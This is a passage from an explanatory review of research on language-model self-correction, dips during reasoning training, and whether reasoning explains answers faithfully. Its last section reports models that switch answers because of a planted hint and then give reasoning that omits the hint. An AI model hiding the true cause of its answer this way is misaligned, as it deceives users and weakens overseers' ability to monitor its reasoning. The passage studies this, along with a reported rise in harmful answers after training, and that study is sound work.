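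The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same answers to reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the models harder to switch answers added more new mistakes than corrections. This resembles a shift in response bias towards calling answers wrong.

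The repair rate may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that strong models no longer make the shallow mistakes that are easy to fix. If so, the break-even point falls as accuracy rises, but a comparison of so few models can't establish this.

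### Early tests without outside feedback

In 2023, many researchers thought that models could improve their reasoning by criticizing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after two rounds of review.

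| Model | School maths, before | School maths, after | Common sense, before | Common sense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 changed its answer to about 334 of the 1,319 maths problems, and roughly 16 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the 1,221 commonsense questions, about 415 more went from right to wrong. These questions were multiple-choice with plausible wrong options, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards picking a different option. The other models answered only 200 questions of each kind, so GPT-4 Turbo's losses amount to two or three answers and could be due to chance.

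Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on the commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But a model that never reviews a right answer can't spoil one, so *h* is zero and any correction raises the score. With five options per question, GPT-3.5 would have reached about 88% in two rounds if it had guessed among the options it hadn't tried whenever it was wrong.

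Other gains came from poor first answers. In one study, self-critique raised a model's score from 44% to 67% on a task that required it to write sentences containing certain words, but the review instructions were more informative than the original ones. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first request, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%. The gains of Zhang's smaller Llama model may have a similar explanation. It initially solved only 17.4% of the problems, while Llama 2, an older but larger model, solved 62% of them, so its first answers were probably not its best.

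Self-critique also takes computation that a model could use for fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote among separate answers. When both methods used nine answers per maths problem, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no convincing evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks when researchers merely asked them to. Models could often improve an answer once they had reliable feedback, but they were poor at producing that feedback themselves. The survey found exceptions where an answer splits into parts that are easy to check. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

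### Training models to correct themselves

The survey also found that models could learn to correct themselves from large amounts of training data, often more than 100,000 examples. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed why supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, the obvious way to use such data, often fails.

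Researchers collected cases in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a maths problem wrongly and then corrected itself, and trained the model to imitate them. They also tried a second training set, which paired wrong answers with separate right ones. Every example in both sets called for a change, so they made another version of each that included some right answers the model should keep. The table gives results on 500 test problems.

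| Training | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 23 | 79 | 207 |
| Successful corrections | 277 | 27 | 98 | 206 |
| Successful corrections, plus answers to keep | 268 | 13 | 11 | 270 |
| Paired answers | 262 | 27 | 18 | 271 |
| Paired answers, plus answers to keep | 275 | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| Reinforcement learning | 300 | 29 | 7 | 322 |

Training on successful corrections alone made checking slightly more harmful than before, as the model had seen no examples of leaving an answer alone. Adding examples of answers to keep prevented most of the damage, but it also taught the model to make few changes. In the paired version, it never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

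Kumar and colleagues give two reasons. First, a model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer and repeating it, so it doesn't need to learn to find mistakes. Second, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training on the paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. This decline during training was in the model's skill at correction, not its overall accuracy.

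To solve this, they used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, they rewarded the model for a correct second answer while keeping its first answers close to the original model's, which stopped it from improving its first answer and then repeating it. In the second, they rewarded both answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse. The trained model changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 30% before training. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%. Its break-even point rose from 24% to 86%, mostly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

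Training only on first answers produced the best first attempts, at 61.8% correct, but checking lowered accuracy to 59.4%. Learning to solve problems had not taught the model to judge its own solutions well enough to improve them.

The same approach worked for programming. A model trained with reinforcement learning improved from 52.4% to 64.6% when it reviewed its own programs. A model trained on paired answers was almost as good at repairing another model's programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but reviewing its own programs lowered its score from 56.1% to 54.3%.

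### Missing mistakes in one's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares more directly how models handle their own mistakes and other people's. Tsui put the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply too.

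Tsui measured the gap as

1 − (share corrected in the model's text) / (share corrected in the user's text).

Fourteen models that had not learned to reason at length corrected, on average, 64.5% fewer errors in their own replies than in users' messages. A model with this gap that corrected 80 out of 100 errors in users' messages would correct only about 28 out of 100 in its own replies. Reasoning models had little or no gap.

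The likely cause is the training data. Most ordinary sets of example answers contain hardly any words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples of long reasoning are full of them. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 of these reasoning examples, the gap shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, shrank the gap by 89% on average.

These figures are less encouraging than they look because every answer in the benchmark contains an error. As with a test made up only of false headlines, a model that treated everything as wrong could do well. Kumar and colleagues tested models on both right and wrong answers, which may be one reason they found less benefit from imitation.

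Models also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so making the mistakes look like the user's wasn't enough for the models to catch most of them.

### Reasoning models that check as they go

Reasoning models often review their work before giving a final answer, without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight such models. For each possible answer a model reached, they checked whether its later reasoning changed that answer.

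Over 90% of the later passages confirmed the answer the model already had, right or wrong. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On average, checking helped these models, unlike the ones that Huang and colleagues tested.

Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on solutions with different amounts of checking. Training on solutions with more checking raised final accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers. Checking after the first answer added only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that the solutions with more checking helped because they showed several ways of solving the same problem.

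Checking can be worthwhile even when most checks find no error. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 85% to 95% of checks on intermediate steps uncovered no error. If 10% of checks find an error and a solution contains ten checks, the model still corrects one mistake per solution on average. But Long and colleagues could cut up to 20% of the model's text without losing accuracy by skipping the kinds of checks that had rarely found errors before.

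Some checks don't improve the answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), Ding, Chen and colleagues studied 6,023 solutions from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The solutions contained an average of 106 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", and wrong solutions contained twice as many as right ones. Inserting one "wait" made another about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens, so a single "wait" could start a loop. In one example, the model found the right answer but kept verifying it until it reached its length limit.

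As with long reasoning, wrong solutions may contain more of these words just because the problems were harder. Ding and colleagues therefore stopped the model from using them. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its solutions became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Most of this model's hesitation was useless but did little harm to accuracy.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed small and medium-sized models through reinforcement learning and collected over a million solutions. The models switched to a different approach partway through in about 6% of them, and those solutions were usually less accurate. Switching did not become more common with training, and there was no consistent point at which it changed from harmful to helpful. That counts against one possible valley, in which a model first learns to doubt itself badly and later learns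 to do it well. But the models may have switched mainly on problems they were already failing.

The same models did improve when the researchers asked them to reconsider answers they were uncertain about, gaining 8.4 points in accuracy on a set of maths problems. This may be because uncertain answers are more often wrong, in which case the revision formula implies that a model has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to change to wrong ones.

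Zhang tried a similar approach, using signals such as confidence in the first answer to decide which answers a model should review. On the reading questions, reviewing everything lowered one Qwen model's score from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. But selection blocked useful changes on questions about cause and effect, where another Qwen model rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it reviewed everything and stayed at 56.1% with selection. Zhang describes these comparisons as exploratory because it isn't fully clear from the records that the selection rules and the final scores came from separate questions.

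Developers can also train a model to stop at the right time. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions in which a model reached the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes the whole of such a solution, including the part that found the answer. Lee and colleagues instead rewarded each stretch of reasoning that led to a right answer and penalized each one that led away from it. Adding this to the better of two standard methods raised a small model's average score on four maths tests from 58.1% to 59.5%, though its score on one of the tests fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The trained model's correct solutions contained more cases of noticing a contradiction and resolving it, so the model had not simply learned to check less.

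### Where self-checking clearly helps

Self-checking works best when verifying an answer is much easier than finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on several kinds of task. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must label each variable true or false so that every part of a formula holds. Finding labels that work can be very hard, but a model can check a proposed solution by going through the formula one part at a time.

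The table gives Claude Haiku 4.5's results as percentages of all questions. The reasoning tasks come from BBEH, a difficult collection, and the expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT puzzles | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Reasoning, open answers | 28.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
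| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

Checking improved all five models' scores on the puzzles and removed about two thirds of their mistakes on average. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 97% to 100%, so even a strong solver can gain from checking when it almost never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one.

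On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 2.5 of the 11 points it had right at first, so the small overall gain looks more like the result of guessing again than of successful checking. Across the reasoning tasks, models gained more from checking when the answers were easier to verify, although Stav and colleagues had other language models rate how easy that was.

On open-ended tasks, a model can do better on a second attempt without much understanding of what went wrong in the first. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models did a task that included writing new trick questions without copying known ones. Every model did better after reflecting on its first attempt, but 85% of the reflection attempts repeated the same kind of mistake. Simply asking a model to try again worked about as well as some of the more detailed instructions for reflection.

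### Tests, tools and proof checkers

An outside check can prevent the main harm of self-critique. If it sends back only wrong answers, the model has no opportunity to spoil a right one, and accuracy becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*,

which can't be lower than *a*. The model that fell from 80% to 78% by checking its own work would instead rise to 86%.

An imperfect check can still raise accuracy. Suppose 80% of a model's programs are correct, and a set of software tests wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones and catches 60% of the faulty ones. If the model breaks every correct program that the tests reject and repairs half of the faulty ones they catch, its accuracy rises to 84.4%.

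In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found wide agreement that models can improve their answers with reliable outside feedback. A model can get such feedback by running a program to see whether it works, searching the web for evidence about a factual claim, or submitting a mathematical proof to a proof assistant, which checks each step against formal rules. Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test of correction by web search should also let the model search before its first answer. Otherwise, the gain may come from the extra information rather than from finding a mistake.

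Outside checks also have gaps. Tests can miss faults in cases they don't cover, and web pages can be wrong. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Even when a check correctly finds an error, the model may fail to fix it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong models failed to fix their programs even with partial feedback such as test cases. In such cases *f* is close to zero, so the check leaves the model about as accurate as before.

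## Do models get worse partway through learning to reason?

Many models get worse at first when developers train them to imitate long worked solutions. Larger models usually recover and finish well above their starting point, but some of the smallest never get back to it. Part of the drop in scores comes from answers that run on until they reach a length limit, so the models may reason better than their scores suggest. Most of these experiments vary how much a model has learned, so they directly test whether performance drops and then recovers.

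### A few thousand worked solutions

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on different numbers of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The solutions often included checks and second attempts, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. Five of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three were Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, and one was Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion. All nine could already follow instructions and solve some maths problems.

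They made six training sets, with 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 problems, and used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of each model on each set. They then gave every copy three maths tests (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), asked each question four or eight times, and averaged the scores.

Accuracy fell in all three families after training on 8,000 solutions. The largest Qwen model dropped from 50% to 45%, but it was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 solutions and reached 66% after 32,000. The Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters rose slightly above its starting accuracy only after 32,000 solutions. Gemma fell from 24% to about 6% and recovered only to 15% after 220,000 solutions. The smallest Qwen model started at 14% and ended at 11%.

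The larger models' scores fell and then recovered. The two smallest models recovered only partly, so training left them worse than before, at least in the amounts tested.

A weakness of the design is that other training settings changed along with the amount of data. A model learns through a series of updates, each based on a batch of examples. Luo and colleagues used batches of 8 for the smallest training set and 128 for the two largest, and repeated the smaller sets more often. Given their settings, every copy received between 3,000 and 4,000 updates. But for the copies that saw 8,000 solutions, each update used far fewer examples and was probably more erratic, which could explain some of the fall.

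### Learning the phrases before the skill

Luo and colleagues think that models pick up the style of careful reasoning before they can reason carefully. They searched the Qwen models' answers for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", and had another language model judge whether each answer contained self-reflection. Fewer than 5% of answers did before training, and about 75% did after training on 8,000 solutions. In the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, answers with self-reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest.

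They think accuracy fell because longer answers give errors more chances to build up. They tested this on 400 arithmetic problems of 5 to 15 operations, which require little knowledge or strategy. After training on 8,000 solutions, the accuracy of the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. With more training, its accuracy gradually recovered.

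One problem ends with adding 59, 71 and 60 to 11,250. Before the training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got the right answer, 11,440. After training on 8,000 solutions, it split 59 into 50 and 9, then added 50 to 11,250 and got 11,290 instead of 11,300. It rechecked the sum several times, made the same mistake, wrote that the steps were correct and answered 11,430. After training on 64,000 solutions, it still checked its work at length, but it got the sum right.

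This example supports the idea of imitated reflection better than the idea that errors simply build up. The model failed at a sum it could do before, and its checks repeated the mistake. If each check had been an independent attempt, one of them would probably have caught it. The copy trained on 64,000 solutions also wrote a long answer and was right, so length alone does not make an answer wrong.

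Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, suggest why a half-trained model might repeat itself. Suppose a strong model, the teacher, takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates something it already knows 30% of the time. A weaker model, the student, learns from the teacher's solutions. Restating is easy to imitate, but the useful step differs from problem to problem. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, the best it can do is give each of them 14%. Restating, at 30%, is now its most likely move. In general, if the teacher restates with probability *p* and the student can't distinguish *n* possible steps, restating becomes the most likely move whenever

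(1 − *p*)/*n* < *p*.

A student that always makes its most likely move will then get stuck in a loop. On AIME problems with this setting, a student with 1.5 billion parameters got stuck repeating the same text in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher. In one case, Pipis and colleagues let the teacher take over just before the student got stuck, and the teacher made good progress.

If the student later learned to tell the steps apart, it should escape these loops and recover. But Pipis and colleagues compared finished models and did not follow one through training. Luo and colleagues also let their models sometimes choose less likely moves, which makes loops rarer.

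*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by mathematics. In its simplified setting, a model learns from worked examples of gradient descent, a method that improves a guess in small steps. What it learns depends on its training budget,

*φ* = *τ*(*K* − 1),

where *τ* measures the number of training tasks and *K* is the number of steps in each example. With a large enough budget, the model learns the method itself and can carry on beyond the length of its examples. With a smaller one, its error can keep growing the longer it reasons.

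Some finished models also reason at length without getting far. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles that require a chain of 11 inferences. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, wrote about 6,000 tokens per puzzle and reached an average depth of 4.8 inferences. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and its long reasoning switched off got almost as deep (4.7) in about 700 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 10.3 in about 3,500 tokens. These models differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, but the comparison shows that the length of an answer is a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning.

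### Following one model through its training

The best evidence for a valley comes from Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), who tested the same model at many points in its training in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained it on 20,480 maths problems with long, correct solutions by a larger Qwen3 model, going through the set eight times in 640 updates of 256 examples each.

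The researchers repeated the training three times with different random choices. The table shows the average percentages and the length, in tokens, of answers to the maths test.

| Updates | Maths (MATH500) | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Length of maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 1,300 |
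| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 22,700 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 7,300 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 6,100 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 5,300 |

This result meets the requirements for a valley set out earlier. The scores fall well below their starting point and then rise well above it, and the fall comes at the same stage in all three runs. The fall is also far larger than the differences between runs, which are mostly about one percentage point at the 20th update.

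The model was trained on maths, and its maths score dipped only briefly, passing its starting level by the 40th update. Its ability to follow instructions took more than 160 updates to recover. A developer who tested only maths, and only at the end of the first pass, would have missed both dips.

Even at the 20th update, the model had improved on AIME 2024, a much harder maths test, from 14.7% to 24.3% accuracy. Perhaps long reasoning was already helping with problems the model could rarely solve before, while lowering its accuracy on problems it could solve with short reasoning. By the end of training, the model solved 66% of the AIME problems, a gain that outweighs the dip for a developer who finishes the training.

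The valley also appeared when Ren and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's solutions instead, and when they trained the model on programming. Results varied more across other models. IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 fell from 74.5% to 20.1% on MATH500 and then climbed to 92.9%, but its ability to follow instructions never fully recovered. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 26.3% to 65.3% in the first 20 updates, slipped to 59.5% and ended at 89.1%, so its dip on this test stayed well above its starting score.

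The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 42.9%, then recovered to 56.2%. Its maths answers were still about 17,000 tokens long at the end of training. In one answer, it found the right candidates early but then rechecked the same three numbers dozens of times until it ran out of space. This matches the finding by Luo and colleagues that the smallest models recover least, though this one improved on a broad test of knowledge.

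Ren and colleagues argue that some earlier studies underestimated this kind of training because they stopped training too soon. When they trained the model on the problems only once, with smaller updates, its maths score rose from 77.8% to 82.2%, but its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 40.5%. A study that ended there would have reported that learning maths damages other abilities. Most trials of debiasing training have a similar limitation, since they tested only one amount of training.

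One harm, a decline in safety, did last. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 20.0% of the dangerous requests in a safety test before training, and to 53.7% after the full training. A copy trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning did so for 23.3%.

### Answers that never finish

A model can score lower without reasoning worse if it doesn't finish its answers. Ren and colleagues limited answers to 32,768 tokens. At the 20th update, the model's answers averaged 22,700 tokens on MATH500 and 27,300 on a broad test of knowledge, so the limit probably cut off many of them.

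Their counts of reflective phrases also suggest that the model had trouble stopping. When programming accuracy was at its lowest, wrong answers contained about one phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck" per 1,000 tokens. By the 40th update that rate was 17, yet accuracy had returned to its starting level, so imitated reflection can't be the main cause of the dip. The model seems to have learned to keep writing before it learned to reconsider its work or to stop.

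In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 51,200 updates each. A copy trained once on each of 51,200 examples answered 17% of the test questions correctly, while a copy trained 32 times on each of 1,600 examples answered 39%. Copies trained once on each example finished 24% of their answers within 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% for copies trained 32 times on each example.

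Assuming unfinished answers never counted as correct, the first copy got about 70% of its finished answers right, compared with about 44% for the second. This suggests that the first copy's low score came largely from not finishing. It doesn't mean the first copy reasoned better, because the problems a model finishes are usually the easier ones.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a similar result for Cantonese models that were trained on pairs of better and worse answers after supervised fine-tuning. In a model with 30 billion parameters, this later stage cut the share of answers that hit the length limit on a broad knowledge test from 33.7% to 7.9%, and the score rose by 15.9 points. A smaller model had lost 20.5 points on average during fine-tuning and regained 10.2 of them in the later stage. The developers attribute the loss to faulty reasoning rather than forgotten knowledge, because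 scores rose again in every category of question.

The 16,384-token limit on answer length may also explain part of the fall in accuracy in *Through the Valley*. After training on 8,000 solutions, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 3,600 tokens per answer on the arithmetic problems. The average would be the same if 19% of the answers had reached the limit and the rest had stayed at 600 tokens, and those unfinished answers could then account for much of the lost accuracy. But the model that answered 11,430 did finish its answer, so the limit doesn't explain all the errors.

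To tell the two problems apart, researchers could stop each answer early and make the model commit to a result, as Gong and colleagues did in their tests of theory of mind. If accuracy at the bottom of the dip then returned to its starting level, the model could still reason but would have lost the ability to stop, though either problem leaves the user without a correct answer.

### Is it learning reasoning or a style?

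Models seem to learn a good deal from the form of a solution, even when its content is wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo 3 on solutions that reached the right answer and another on solutions that reached a wrong one. After 16 passes through the data, the copy trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on graduate-level science, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the other copy. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems and so contained more useful attempts.

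Ren and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained their main model on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contained a lot of trial and error and hardly any mathematical knowledge, but the model's score on MATH500 rose from 77.8% to 91.5%. A weaker model with 20 billion parameters gained less than one point from the same training. A model may need to know enough mathematics before it can use new habits of searching and checking.

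Poor examples can do lasting harm. When the main model learned from short human-written solutions of mixed quality, its maths score fell to 74.8% and its programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, with little or no sign of recovery. This resembles the lie-detection course that taught students the wrong signs, because in both cases more practice doesn't fix a bad method.

Small models may also do better with a simpler style. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gained about 15 points on average from long solutions, while one with 1.5 billion scored over 10 points lower on two maths tests after training on long solutions than after training on short ones. Luo and colleagues object that such comparisons used only small training sets, and their own 1.5-billion-parameter model did eventually benefit from long solutions. *CoT-Valve*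 (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that solutions are harder for models to learn from when they are excessively long or excessively short.

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still lists the sharp fall in performance after a little training on long solutions among the known problems of small models. It also describes several attempts to avoid this fall, such as starting with shorter or easier solutions and mixing long solutions with short ones. But Fu and colleagues found that mixing can leave models unable to reason deeply in either style.

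A developer who has only a few thousand solutions may be able to get past the drop in performance by training on them repeatedly. Kopiczko and colleagues found that 128 passes over 400 examples beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 points. Ren and colleagues' model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over 2,500 examples, compared with 48.0% after one pass over 20,000, with the same number of updates.

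Repeating training data helps only up to a point. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for a fixed number of updates, so more passes meant a smaller dataset. Average accuracy rose from 8.4% with one pass over the data to 29.1% with eight, but was 12.4% with 128.

### Before and during reinforcement learning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a model's score between the two stages can be misleading. Luo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to three small Qwen models, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared copies that had first been fine-tuned on 0, 8,000 or 128,000 long solutions.

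The copies fine-tuned on 8,000 solutions stayed behind those with no fine-tuning throughout reinforcement learning. The copies fine-tuned on 128,000 solutions improved faster and finished well ahead. This was true even of the smallest model, which scored below its original level after fine-tuning but finished 13% above the baseline. A developer who tested that model only before reinforcement learning would have wrongly concluded that the fine-tuning wasn't useful.

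The length limit may also have contributed. The researchers cut off attempts at 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning, so a model that tended to ramble would have had fewer rewarded attempts to learn from.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at first and then worse. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems, rewarding it whenever an automatic grader accepted its program. In the first 50 updates, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81%. By the 200th update, that share had fallen almost to zero, although the problems and the reward had stayed the same.

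That was a single run, but a similar pattern appeared when Lin repeated shorter rounds of training with two sizes of model. After ten rounds of 20 updates, the larger model ended with an average of 11.8%. When Lin stopped each round near its expected peak and carried the best checkpoint forward, the average was 22.2%, though in only three runs. Replacing the basic training method with GRPO, a more modern one, raised the average from 11.8% to 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical round.

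Lin's explanation is that early updates strengthen useful habits the model already has, while later ones narrow it to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews other studies that support this, in which reinforcement learning made models' answers less varied. The loss of variety improved accuracy at first, but too much of it could make further training useless or even harmful, especially on unfamiliar questions.

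An outside check can stop a model from changing right answers to wrong ones when it revises them, but Lin's results show that training on the check's verdicts can still ruin the model. Ren and colleagues' model was in a valley at its 20th update and needed more training, whereas the training of Lin's model needed to stop at its 50th. Someone who sees only a falling score can't tell whether to continue or stop, so it helps to save checkpoints and keep the best one.

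### Does the training make models overconfident?

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to answer "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with any chance of being right then earns more on average than "I don't know".

For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and say "I don't know" to the other 40. If training teaches it to guess instead, it will get about 10 of those 40 right, which raises its accuracy from 60% to about 70%, but it will also give about 30 wrong answers where it used to give none.

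A developer could instead take away *c* points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth making only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75% likely.

A developer could also reward calibration directly by having the model state its confidence and subtracting its Brier score, the measure used in the forecasting tournaments, from its reward. The model would then earn less reward on average if it overstated its confidence.

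In the experiments on reasoning training, Lin rewarded only correct results, as did Luo and colleagues, so a model earned nothing for giving up on a problem it couldn't solve. The supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap, because keeping only solutions with the right final answer removes almost every example of a model giving up on such a problem.

The evidence is mixed on whether training models to reason leads them to make up more false information. According to Hu and colleagues, Yao and others found that models with only supervised fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning tended to make up more, while the two stages together could reduce the problem. This would be another valley, in which models do worse after one stage of training than after neither or both. But Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increased made-up information even after supervised fine-tuning. A third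 study found that letting models reason for longer did not reliably make their factual answers more accurate.

A model can make something up and still express doubt about it, so made-up information doesn't necessarily show poor calibration. Kopiczko and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence by looking at the probabilities Olmo 3 assigned to each next token in solutions it had not trained on. With more training passes, the model became more certain of its predictions but gave less probability to the tokens that actually came next. At the same time, its answers to test questions became more accurate.

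The beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's study also became overconfident while their diagnoses were improving. However, a model can be overconfident about the next word without being overconfident about its answer, because there are many good ways to word a solution.

To test whether calibration dips partway through training, researchers would need to ask a model at several checkpoints how sure it is of its answers, and include some questions that nobody could answer. Ren and colleagues have published their intermediate checkpoints, so others could run this test on the model that showed the clearest dip in accuracy.

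## Do models use reasoning to justify answers they have already reached?

Language models sometimes give one reason for an answer when something else, such as a hint in the question, produced it. Models trained to reason at length still do this, but less often than ordinary models in most comparisons.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out the cause of its answer by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Asking the model why it chose an answer isn't enough, because the reply might be another rationalization.

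In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that models can use reasoning to justify answers they have already reached. In one version of their test, the right answer to every example question was in the same position, and models then tended to choose that position in a new question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the models' reasoning gave a different explanation and did not refer to the examples.

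Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a model which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly chose the Mississippian culture. They added a hint that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam culture was associated with the temple-mound builders and did not mention the professor. Someone who saw only the second response could not tell what had decided the answer.

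When the professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, its reasoning described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The rates for reasoning models from Alibaba and Google were 47% and 68%, and no ordinary model exceeded 13%. Other hints were harder to detect from the reasoning. When a user replied that an answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model gave that as its reason for switching.

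Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the hints, but too few to explain acknowledgment rates as low as 7%. Chua and Evans found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, while the hints changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers.

### How often do newer models acknowledge a hint?

Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then used 498 questions to test 12 reasoning models that anyone can download with similar hints, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 75% of the time.

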